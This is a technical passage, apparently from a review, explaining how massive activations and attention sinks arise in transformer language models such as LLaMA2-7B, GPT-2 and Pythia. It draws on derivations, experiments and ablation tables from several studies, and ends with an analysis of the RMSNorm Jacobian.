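The last line of the paper's derivation is λ√d cos θ, which omits the squares. The previous line squares the projection, so the correct form is d cos² θ.

The large eigenvalue comes from certain intermediate coordinates i, where Sun and colleagues found very large entries Dₖᵢ and nearly parallel rows gᵢ and uᵢ. If gᵢ = a s and uᵢ = b s, the i-th term of Qₖ is Dₖᵢ a b s sᵀ, which has a single non-zero eigenvalue, Dₖᵢ a b. Matrices this large occur only at the spike coordinates in the step-up and step-down blocks. Oh and colleagues zeroed rows of this kind when they disabled the Llama models.

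A made-up example shows how selective the amplifier is. With d = 4,096, two spike coordinates have λ = 1 and λ = −0.59, and an ordinary coordinate has λ = 0.001. These eigenvalues are chosen so that a cosine of 0.8 gives outputs close to the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B.

| cos θ | Output, λ = 1 | Output, λ = −0.59 | Output, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2,621 | −1,547 | 2.6 |
| 0.44 | 793 | −468 | 0.8 |
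| 0.10 | 41 | −24 | 0.04 |
| 0.016 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.001 |

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, with s. Fewer than one in a billion would reach 0.1. Hidden states are not random, but the network must still move a token's hidden state specifically towards s before unusually large values appear.

The spike coordinates also share nearly the same s, so they rise together, and the ratio between any two of them is the ratio of their eigenvalues at any angle. LLaMA2-7B's four massive values fit this well if the two largest belong to one token and the two smallest to the other. The two largest, 2,622 and 1,547, have a ratio of 1.69, and the two smallest, 802 and 477.3, have a ratio of 1.68.

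### Why first tokens and delimiters trigger it

In all seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98 percent of the vocabulary spikes when placed first. Their explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself. Its attention weight is always 1, so the softmax has no effect, and the attention block multiplies the normalised state by a fixed matrix:

attention output = (Σ over heads W_O W_V) x̃

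The same matrix applies in every prompt, so training can shape it to turn first tokens towards s. Later tokens mix in information from the tokens before them, so they usually point in other directions.

This explains how the network can treat every first token alike, but not why a fixed matrix turns nearly every token in the vocabulary towards the same direction. One clue is that training seldom updated the initial vectors of the rare characters that don't spike, so those vectors have hardly moved from their random starting values. Perhaps the matrix relies on some component that training gives to all common tokens, though Sun and colleagues do not test this.

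Periods and newlines reach the same state in a different way. RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so a vector comes out longer than others if its large coordinates are the ones with large scales. Sun and colleagues found that the initial vectors of delimiters match the scales in this way in the early attention blocks. Many heads then make a delimiter attend mostly to itself, regardless of the context. The delimiter is then in nearly the same situation as a first token, and the fixed matrices turn it towards s too.

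### One layer or one channel?

Shi and colleagues trace the large values to a single "massive emergence layer", which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Before this layer, the first token's vector is about as long as the other tokens' vectors after RMSNorm. In layer 7, the normalisation before the feed-forward block makes the first token's vector much longer, because its large coordinates are multiplied by the largest learned scales. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further.

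Shi and colleagues removed the normalisation step and the feed-forward block separately to test what each does. Without the normalisation step, the massive activations still appeared and lasted through the network, but they were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, they still emerged in the middle layers and then gradually faded. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activations, while the normalisation step sets their scale. The second result also shows that other layers can produce elevated values to some extent, which weakens the claim that massive activations all start in one layer.

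Their layer numbers agree with those of Sun and colleagues for Qwen3-8B (layer 7). For Qwen2.5-7B they give layer 4, the earlier of its two step-up blocks. The results for the Llama 3.1 family are less clear. Shi and colleagues find that massive activations emerge in layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7 of its instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues place the emergence in layer 2 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Different definitions may account for some of the difference, since Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output above 100, while Shi and colleagues look for a jump of several hundred times over the previous layer.

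Mao and colleagues trace the large values to a single coordinate of the step-up block's input, which they call the massive activation gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894. For the first token of one random string, this coordinate was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. For the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

To check that the coordinate matters and not just the presence of a large number, they fed the block random vectors from a distribution that occasionally yields very large values. Massive activations appeared in the output when they swapped the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742. With heavier-tailed distributions, which put larger values at coordinate 894, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400.

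They also prove a limit theorem. Let coordinate i of the input have the value c and hold the rest fixed. As c grows,

FFN(x̃) = c² y* + o(c²), with y* = Σⱼ αⱼ ωⱼ

where ωⱼ is column j of D scaled to length 1, and o(c²) stands for terms that become negligible compared with c². The coefficient αⱼ is Gⱼᵢ Uⱼᵢ times the length of column j when Gⱼᵢ is positive, and zero otherwise. The zeros arise because SiLU shuts off intermediate coordinates with very negative inputs. For coordinate 894, a single column of D accounts for 99.98 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients. That column has the shape of the massive activations, with a few huge entries and many small ones. The block's output is therefore approximately this column multiplied by a large number, which again gives the massive values fixed ratios.

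The same method found a gating channel in all six models. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, it is coordinate 310. In half of the models, the channel's value has to be very negative instead of very positive. Two or three columns contribute to the large values in every model except LLaMA-3.2-1B. Mao and colleagues had to adjust the search for QwQ-32B because several of the coordinates that differed most between tokens already carried massive activations.

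Their theorem doesn't rely on the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged, which they tested by comparing Gx̃ with SiLU(Gx̃) for first tokens. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA2-7B but only 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B. The low similarity in the last two models limits the derivation by Sun and colleagues, though perhaps less than it seems to. The comparison covers thousands of intermediate coordinates, and the quadratic form requires SiLU to leave its input nearly unchanged only on the few that feed the massive activations.

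The two accounts are closely related, because a gating channel is the direction s when s lies almost along one coordinate axis. The account by Shi and colleagues may explain why one coordinate stands out, since a large learned scale there would enlarge it just before it enters the block. None of the three groups checked whether s, the gating channel and the largest scales coincide in the same model.

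### Lowering the gating channel

Mao and colleagues ran ten ordinary sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B, overwriting only coordinate 894 of the first token with a chosen value. They then measured the sink score (the average share of attention that the first token receives) in the next layer.

| Value at coordinate 894 | Sink score |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above | about 0.89 |
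| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

Almost the entire drop occurs between −2.5 and −7.5, and the ten sentences behave very similarly. This range is odd because ordinary tokens have values near zero at this coordinate and no massive activations, yet setting the first token's value to zero leaves its sink score at 0.89. If this coordinate alone determined whether the token acts as a sink, a value of zero should be enough to stop it.

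Either the rest of the first token's input can still trigger massive activations when coordinate 894 is near zero, or the attention sink survives without them. Mao and colleagues' data don't distinguish these possibilities, because they show the activations themselves at only two settings, +25, where they are present, and −25, where they are gone. The coordinate clearly has a strong influence, but "controls" may overstate it.

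### Which parts of the design matter?

The quadratic amplifier explains why the values appear suddenly, but networks without it also develop large values. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time.

| Change | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Older feed-forward block without a gate | 3,369 | 10.1 |
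| One linear layer as the feed-forward block | 688 | 12.5 |
| Attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks | 637 | 10.8 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

With linear layers or attention alone, the values build up gradually over several layers and stay much smaller. The older feed-forward block doesn't multiply two projections together, but in a single step it still produces values almost as large as those from the gated block. Gating is therefore one efficient way to produce massive activations, but it isn't required.

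Changing the normalisation has a greater effect. An extra RMSNorm limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value at one coordinate can't shrink the others. Both changes greatly reduced the largest values without raising perplexity. A model of this size evidently doesn't need massive activations to predict text well if it never learned to rely on them.

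### Growth during training

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed the values through more than 150 saved checkpoints for each model in Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In each layer they tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median. A curve with five parameters fits this ratio closely:

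r(t) = A e^(−κx) log x + K, with x = τt + t₀

where t is the training step. The logarithm produces a fast early rise, and the exponential can later turn it into a decline towards K. The curve describes the growth but doesn't explain it.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, looked for the causes of these large values using Pythia checkpoints and small models of their own. Which coordinates become largest seems to depend on chance, since three copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds have no coordinate in common among their top three. Within a run, the largest coordinates are settled early. In one copy, the final top three were already the three largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the first token's squared length grew from 55 to 99 percent as the other large coordinates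 shrank.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. To isolate its effect, McClendon and colleagues restarted a model with 51 million parameters from a checkpoint near its peak. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but fell by 11 percent with weight decay at a constant learning rate. The largest activation was noisier, and in the run with weight decay it levelled off instead of falling.

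The size of the peak follows a simple balance. Suppose that training enlarges the weights that write a massive activation of size m with a force c/m, while weight decay pulls them back with a force ρm, where ρ is the decay coefficient. Growth stops when

c/m = ρm, so m = √(c/ρ)

Quadrupling the weight decay ρ would then halve the peak. Across several values of ρ, the measured peaks scaled roughly as ρ^(−1/2), and with ρ = 0 no peak appeared during the run. McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to match this measurement, so the agreement is not an independent test. The balance also doesn't explain the later decline, because at ordinary weight decay the weights that write the largest value kept growing while the value fell.

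In the seven-billion-parameter runs, too, removing weight decay raised the largest activation, from 3,818 to 12,275, and slightly worsened perplexity. Weight decay therefore limits massive activations, but something else must be causing them to grow.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may be partly responsible. AdamW, the usual choice, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a small but steady gradient produces a sizeable step. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradients that maintain the large coordinates are about 100 times too weak to offset weight decay, but they are strong enough after AdamW rescales them.

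AdamW also treats each weight separately, which gives individual coordinates a special status that the architecture largely does not give them. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, summarises earlier studies that support this. In those studies, models trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, developed pronounced outlier coordinates, whereas models trained with plain gradient descent had far fewer. Rotating the coordinate system that Adam works in removed the outliers without hurting performance.

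### Do massive activations regulate gradients?

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose a reason why training would favour large values at the first token. During training, gradients flow backwards through attention. If token t gives attention aₜₛ to token s, and gₜ is the gradient arriving at token t's attention output, the gradient on the value vector of s is

∇vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

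Many later tokens attend strongly to a sink, so their gradients add up there. If 1,000 tokens each gave it half their attention and had the same gradient g, the sum would be 500g. Chen and Yao call this a gradient sink. In two Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, they found a sharp peak in the value gradients at the first token and a smaller one in the key gradients.

RMSNorm can counteract this build-up. Its Jacobian J satisfies

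‖J‖ ≤ max|w| / RMS(x)

where w is the vector of learned scales, so a longer hidden state passes back a smaller gradient. Raising a token's root mean square from 0.2 to 48, about what the massive values do in LLaMA2-7B, lowers this limit by a factor of 240. On this view, massive activations are a response to the gradients that attention sinks attract. The forward computation loses little from the larger scale, because the next block reads only the normalised vector.

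Chen and Yao tested the idea by giving the network another way to weaken those gradients. Their modification, V-scale, multiplies each value vector v by ‖v‖²/(‖v‖² + C), where C is a learned positive constant. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the factor is close to zero for them and weakens the gradient that passes back through them. Models trained with V-scale kept their attention sinks, but the first token's hidden state became clearly shorter, as the proposal predicts. V-scale also shrinks the values in the forward pass, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of weaker gradients, and Chen and Yao tried it only on small models.

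McClendon and colleagues tested the inverse relationship by removing large coordinates one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the token's root mean square stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent and had no special effect. The length of the whole vector therefore weakens the gradient, and the massive activation is one contributor to that length. Several coordinates were of similar size in the models they tested, so a single coordinate could matter more in a model like LLaMA2-7B. They also point out that the proposal explains why values should be large enough, but not why they stop growing. Weight decay could limit that growth.

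In one seven-billion-parameter run, Sun and colleagues trained the model only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards, and the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46 to 13 percent. This should have reduced the gradient build-up, but the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. However, they measured the sinks on 64-token sequences, and the model was not trained to predict at such early positions. Its sinks may have been stronger in longer texts.

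## Why does removing them break the network?

In the Llama models, massive activations make the first token an attention sink, where attention heads can put most of their attention without bringing in information about the text. Zeroing these activations removes the sink and the nearly constant vector that it adds to other tokens. The heads then mix the remaining tokens together far more than they did in training. Losing the sink can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2 and Pythia also fail when they lose their largest coordinates, even though their sinks remain. Networks trained from the start with a different normalisation, or with a gate on attention, predict text equally well with much smaller activations.

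### How RMSNorm makes spike tokens alike

RMSNorm limits how large any coordinate can be. Before the learned scale, no coordinate of a normalised vector can exceed √d, which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B. As in the earlier example, a spike token's other coordinates shrink to almost nothing. If C is the set of spike coordinates, the next block therefore receives approximately

x̃ ≈ Σ x̃ⱼ eⱼ, summed over j in C

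where eⱼ has a one at coordinate j and zeros elsewhere.

Spike coordinates keep nearly fixed ratios to one another, so this vector is almost the same for every spike token. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B differed before the step-up block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. The attention heads therefore receive almost identical inputs from a first word such as "Summer" and a period later in the text.

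The keys and values of these tokens inherit this sameness. A key is the matrix W_K times the normalised vector, so

k = W_K x̃ ≈ Σ x̃ⱼ W_K eⱼ, summed over j in C

Each product W_K eⱼ is a single column of W_K. Because only a few columns are involved, the keys of spike tokens usually lie in a one- or two-dimensional subspace of a head's key space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B. These keys also hardly change from one prompt to the next.

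### Why heads attend to them

A huge hidden state does not produce a long key. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token attracts attention because its key forms a small angle with the queries of later tokens. The attention score before the softmax is

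q · k / √m = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √m

so a short key at a favourable angle can score higher than a long key at an unfavourable one. Sun and colleagues (2024) saw this in the scores themselves. Scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while the scores of spike tokens were slightly positive.

The softmax turns such differences into large differences in attention. Suppose a token can attend to 1,000 tokens, the sink has a score of 1, and every other token has a score of −8. The sink then receives 89 percent of the attention. Without the sink, each remaining token's share would grow about ninefold.

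Only some heads have a sink. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in these heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the fixed sink key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. This is not the case in heads without a sink. A head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink key from the keys of ordinary tokens. When they trained seven-billion-parameter models with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, 11.0 percent of the heads had a sink, compared with 46.0 percent in a model with 32 heads of 128 dimensions.

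### A fixed bias in the attention output

Attention to the spike tokens adds a nearly constant vector to the output. Sun and colleagues (2024) showed this by splitting the output at token t into two sums:

outputₜ = Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ (i in S) + Σ aₜᵢ vᵢ (i not in S)

Here S is the set of spike tokens, aₜᵢ is the attention weight from token t to token i, and vᵢ is the value vector of token i. When LLaMA2-7B processed "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", S contained "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was nearly identical at every token and very similar for other inputs, so it works much like a bias term, although the architecture contains no such term.

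The first sum is constant only while the attention to S is constant. If a head gives the sink 90 percent of its attention at one token and 20 percent at another, it adds much less of the fixed vector at the second token and takes in more from the rest of the text. Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the sink as a gate that depends on the input.

The first token is a convenient place for such a constant because every later token can attend to it. Sun and colleagues (2024) suggest that delimiters also work because they carry little meaning, so overwriting their hidden states loses little information.

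Zeroing the two massive values in the earlier example lowers the root mean square from about 48 to 0.2, so the other coordinates rise from about 0.004 to 1 after RMSNorm. The first token then has an ordinary key and a value vector that depends on the word. Heads that relied on the old key lose both their sink and the constant vector, and their attention spreads to tokens that previously received little. In LLaMA2-7B, no later block restores the massive values, so the problem affects nearly all the remaining layers. Mean replacement avoids this because it leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged.

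### What is the sink for?

One explanation is that a sink lets a head do almost nothing. The softmax weights must sum to one, even at tokens where the head has nothing useful to add. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head can put its weight there and leave the residual stream almost unchanged.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In the paper's example, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

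Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that a strong sink can leave the output near zero only if its own value vector is short. If the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then

‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

For a sink with 90 percent of the attention and an output of at most 0.05V, the limit is about 0.17V.

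The same attention pattern can also have the opposite effect. A sink with a long value vector sends a shared update to every token that attends to it, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. They found both kinds of sink in the vision transformer DINOv2. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token.

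Interventions confirmed the difference between the two kinds of sinks. For the first kind, setting the sink's value vector to zero had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector disrupted the final hidden states. For the second kind, the model was sensitive to losing the sink's contribution.

These tests were on vision models, so they don't settle what sinks do in language models. The short value vectors that Gu and colleagues measured favour the idea that heads use the sink to do nothing. This is compatible with the bias account, because a short vector can still be constant, and constant vectors from many heads can add up to a noticeable bias.

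Barbero and colleagues propose a more general purpose, which is to prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' hidden states can become too similar to be useful. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input alters token j after L layers. Their upper bound on this sensitivity has the form

‖∂hⱼ(L) / ∂hᵢ(0)‖ ≤ Kᴸ × Σ over paths from i to j of the product of attention weights

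where K limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change, and the weights are summed over heads, with a small addition for the residual connection. Attention that goes to the sink is not available for paths between other tokens, so the bound becomes smaller. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee lower sensitivity, however, and the derivation ignores how a change to a token alters the attention weights themselves.

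To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". Without the BOS token, the change spread much further through the hidden states, and the attention maps were much smoother. But Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B can barely predict text without this token. The test therefore compares a working model with a broken one, and the stronger mixing could be either a cause or a consequence of the failure.

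The over-mixing account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both, including strong sinks in about 80 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 405B, but the evidence on length is mixed. In the seven-billion-parameter runs by Sun and colleagues (2026), the share of heads with a sink was 42.1 percent at a maximum training length of 256 tokens, 46.3 percent at 1,024 and 46.0 percent at 4,096. The share fell to between 1.2 and 13 percent when they trained only on predictions late in the text. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby words are enough.

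*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that the sink limits mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. RMSNorm may explain the second role. If a token receives most of the attention and its value vector still depends on the word, it sends information about that word to every token that attends to it. Massive activations make the token's other coordinates negligible after RMSNorm, so the value vector barely depends on the word. In support of this account, removing the sink token's value vector brought the sink back even with the massive activations fully suppressed.

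*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) places these effects in three phases. Early layers mix tokens broadly, middle layers mix them little while massive activations are present, and late layers refine them selectively. These phases fit the depths at which the values rise and fall in the Llama models. Chen and Yao's gradient account may explain why training produces large values, but it can't explain why zeroing them breaks a finished network, which computes no gradients when it predicts text.

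### Clamping three coordinates in three models

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) tested whether massive activations cause the sink in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. In each model, Li set the three coordinates with the largest massive activations to zero or to the layer's median throughout the residual stream.

Li measured the average attention to the BOS token and the Kreiss constant, which estimates how strongly differences between tokens can persist or grow when one applies the same attention matrix repeatedly. A value of 1 means no temporary growth. Before computing the constant, Li subtracted the pattern in which every token attends only to the first.

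| Model | BOS attention, before | BOS attention, after | Kreiss constant, before | Kreiss constant, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 1.41 | 7.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 1.94 | 2.40 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 1.63 | 1.14 |

In Llama-3-8B, the attention sink disappeared from layer 3 onwards. Attention from tokens to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed, so the freed attention spread across other tokens. The entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 4 tokens to one over about 47, in sequences of 128. The Kreiss constant rose to roughly the level that Li found after randomly shuffling each token's attention weights. Removing three random coordinates had almost no effect on either measure.

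This is good evidence that massive activations cause the sink in Llama-3-8B and that the sink limits mixing between other tokens. The effect on predictions is harder to interpret, because all three models failed. Cross-entropy loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in one model, 3.4 to 9.2 in another and 3.2 to 14.1 in the third. Li does not say which model each pair of figures belongs to, but the paper usually lists GPT-2, Pythia and Llama in that order. Clamping random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18.

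GPT-2 and Pythia kept their attention sinks but still lost most of their ability to predict text, so the clamped coordinates must do more in these models than maintain sinks. They may carry useful information at ordinary tokens, which Li also altered by clamping whole coordinates and not just the values at the first token. This could also explain why GPT-2's performance barely dropped when Owen and colleagues zeroed only its massive activations, and only once. Losing information at ordinary tokens may also account for some of the damage in Llama-3-8B. Li used only eight sequences and acknowledges that clamping a whole coordinate is a stronger intervention than zeroing single values.

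Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) explain in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* how GPT-2 builds its sink. Each head adds a learned constant b to every query, so the score for token j includes the term b · kⱼ, which is the same for every query. This term is especially large for the first token. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with massive activations. These activations lie at the coordinates that contribute most to b · kⱼ.

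Ran-Milo and colleagues then disabled parts of this circuit and measured the average attention to the first token:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query constants set to zero | 0.251 |
| Three key-matrix columns at massive coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |
| Position vector 1 replaced with position vector 2 | 0.017 |

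The position signal accounts for nearly the whole sink, but the massive coordinates account for only about a third of it. In Li's test, clamping left the sink intact. The one-third figure comes from zeroing columns of the key matrix, which does not change the normalised vector. Clamping the residual stream makes the first token's other coordinates larger after LayerNorm, and those coordinates may then supply the missing attention, though neither study tested this.

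The circuit is also specific to GPT-2's design, since models without query constants or learned position vectors still develop sinks. Li's results also suggest this, and Li attributes the contrast between models to differences in normalisation and position encoding. The experiment can't isolate the cause because it covers only three models, which also differ in size and training data.

The result is less extreme in the smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B than in Llama-3-8B. When the massive activations disappeared, the sink score that Mao and colleagues measured only about halved, to 0.46. Part of the remaining score may come from using short sentences, where early tokens have few others to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would give the first token an average share of 0.2 to 0.3, depending on whether the average includes the first token's attention to itself.

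### Do transformers need massive activations?

Zeroing massive activations can show that a trained network depends on them, but researchers have to train new networks under conditions that discourage them to find out whether the architecture needs them to perform well.

Sun and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 by giving each head an extra learned key k′ and value v′:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √m) [V; v′]

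Every token can attend to this extra pair, which belongs to no token in the text, so a head can learn a sink and a bias directly. The modified model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but had no massive activations. A third model, with a special sink token in front of the text, performed equally well but still developed massive activations. The experiment supports the bias account, although the researchers tried it only on a small model.

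The seven-billion-parameter runs by Sun and colleagues (2026) show that spikes and sinks can occur separately.

| Training setup | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| RMSNorm on queries and keys, and after each block | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
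| Input-dependent gate for each head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Input-dependent gate for each channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Training only on predictions from position 2,048 on | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |

The normalisation changes greatly reduce the spike but leave the sinks in place. The model trained only on late positions has a large spike but almost no sinks, at least on the short sequences used to measure them. Massive activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a sink. Sinks usually form through them in pre-norm models with RMSNorm, where a large value can fix the direction of the normalised vector.

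A gate multiplies the attention output by a learned factor between zero and one. If this factor depends on the current hidden state, the head can reduce its output without a sink. Attention sinks and massive activations then nearly disappear, although the largest activations in these models are still near 200. Models with a fixed gate, which cannot respond to the text, keep most of their sinks. This difference strongly supports the idea that heads use sinks to control how much they contribute.

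The same effect appears in a larger model with 15 billion parameters. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) summarises the results, which come from Zihan Qiu and colleagues. Giving each head its own gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. When all heads shared one gate, activations also shrank, but the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of gating in their own models, which had only about a million parameters.

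Gating may also shift some of the work to a different kind of attention sink. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained, gating eliminated the sinks that let heads do nothing but increased the number that broadcast information.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that the large values are harder to remove than these results suggest. Vemula tests the idea that they arise because the residual stream has two conflicting jobs, acting as working memory and holding the final answer. The study splits the stream into two parts. Layers can write to and erase from the first part but can only add to the second. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from the second part alone. If the conflict caused the large values, the second part should not have any.

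In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, outliers still appeared in the protected stream. Vemula measured their size by averaging each coordinate's magnitude over all tokens and dividing the largest average by the median. In the larger model, this ratio was 7.0 in the protected stream, compared with 28.3 in a standard model. The top coordinate was 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on adding to the protected stream raised this last ratio to 4.69.

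Vemula takes this as evidence that the values serve a function, but the test rules out only one proposed cause. Attention's input still passes through RMSNorm, so the reason for a spike in the working stream remains. The protected stream receives its contents from the working stream, and the outlier was at the same coordinate in both, so it may have been copied over. The standard 290-million-parameter model is also a poor stand-in for Llama, because its top coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere. Vemula trained each model only once.

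In the same study, normalising queries and keys in a 290-million-parameter model lowered the ratio from 28.3 to 6.8 and removed any concentration at the first token, while perplexity stayed within the narrow range of the other models. Vemula's results agree with the larger experiments that a network can learn to predict text without a large spike at the first token. A trained Llama model depends on this spike because its later layers learned to work with the sink that the spike creates.

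## Do small changes do damage, or only large ones?

In the Llama models, small changes to massive activations seem to do almost no harm, while removing them ruins the model. Most of this difference comes from RMSNorm. When massive activations are present, a small change to a token that carries them hardly affects the next block's input, but removing them rotates that input by almost 90 degrees. Natural variation between texts supports this explanation for small changes, and zeroing the activations supports it for large ones. No published experiment seems to scale the activations in steps or reverse their sign, so the effect of changes in between must mostly be calculated.

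### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

Without its learned scale and the tiny constant ε, RMSNorm divides a hidden state h by its length and multiplies it by √d:

n(h) = √d h / ‖h‖

The derivative of ‖h‖ with respect to coordinate j is hⱼ/‖h‖, so the quotient rule gives

∂nᵢ/∂hⱼ = √d (Iᵢⱼ/‖h‖ − hᵢhⱼ/‖h‖³)

where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. If ĥ = h/‖h‖ is the same vector scaled to length one, the whole matrix is

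J = (√d / ‖h‖) (I − ĥĥᵀ)

The first factor equals 1/RMS(h), so doubling the length of h halves the gain on any small change. The second factor removes the part of a change that lies along h, because RMSNorm keeps only the vector's direction. LayerNorm has the same two effects and also removes any change that shifts all coordinates equally.

J is symmetric, so it also shrinks gradients during backpropagation. McClendon and colleagues measured an inverse relationship between the sink token's gradient and its root mean square, which supports the first factor. But removing single coordinates changed the root mean square too little to test the hundredfold differences that occur in LLaMA2-7B.

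Sun and colleagues (2026) also leave out the learned scale, because the next weight matrix can absorb it. Including it would multiply each row of J by a fixed number. Shi and colleagues argue that the scale barely changes the direction of a spike token's vector, because a few coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length, and scaling mostly stretches those. If the scales at the spike coordinates differ, the vector turns, but by nearly the same angle for every input.

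### Removing both spikes from LLaMA2-7B

In LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096 and the two largest activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. Suppose that the other 4,094 coordinates have a typical size of 0.4. This is higher than the median of 0.2, because larger coordinates count for more in a root mean square. The length of the hidden state is then

‖h‖ = √(2557² + 1507² + 4094 × 0.4²) ≈ 2,968

and the gain of RMSNorm is at most 64/2,968, or about 0.02. An ordinary token with 0.4 at every coordinate has a length of 25.6 and a gain of 2.5, more than 100 times higher. The first period or newline, whose spikes are about 802 and 477, has a gain of about 0.07.

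The spike coordinates are even less sensitive than the rest of the spike token, because a change to one of them lies partly along h. The gain is 0.011 at the larger spike and 0.019 at the smaller one. Zeroing a spike has a large effect because the change is enormous. The effect can't come from a high gain at these coordinates, at least in the normalisation step.

Zeroing both spikes moves the hidden state by 2,968, almost exactly opposite to h. The factor I − ĥĥᵀ removes nearly all of this change and leaves a component of length 25.6 perpendicular to h. Multiplying that component by the gain gives a predicted change of about 0.55 in the normalised vector.

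The true change is far larger. Before zeroing, the normalised vector has 55.1 and −32.5 at the spike coordinates and 0.009 elsewhere. Afterwards it has zeros at the spike coordinates and 1.0 elsewhere. The distance between the two vectors is

√(55.1² + 32.5² + 4094 × 0.99²) ≈ 90

so the Jacobian underestimates the change by a factor of about 160. A normalised vector always has length 64, and two such vectors at right angles are 90.5 apart. Zeroing turns the spike token's vector by 89.5 degrees. This result hardly depends on the assumed value of 0.4, since a value of 0.2 also gives a true change of about 90.

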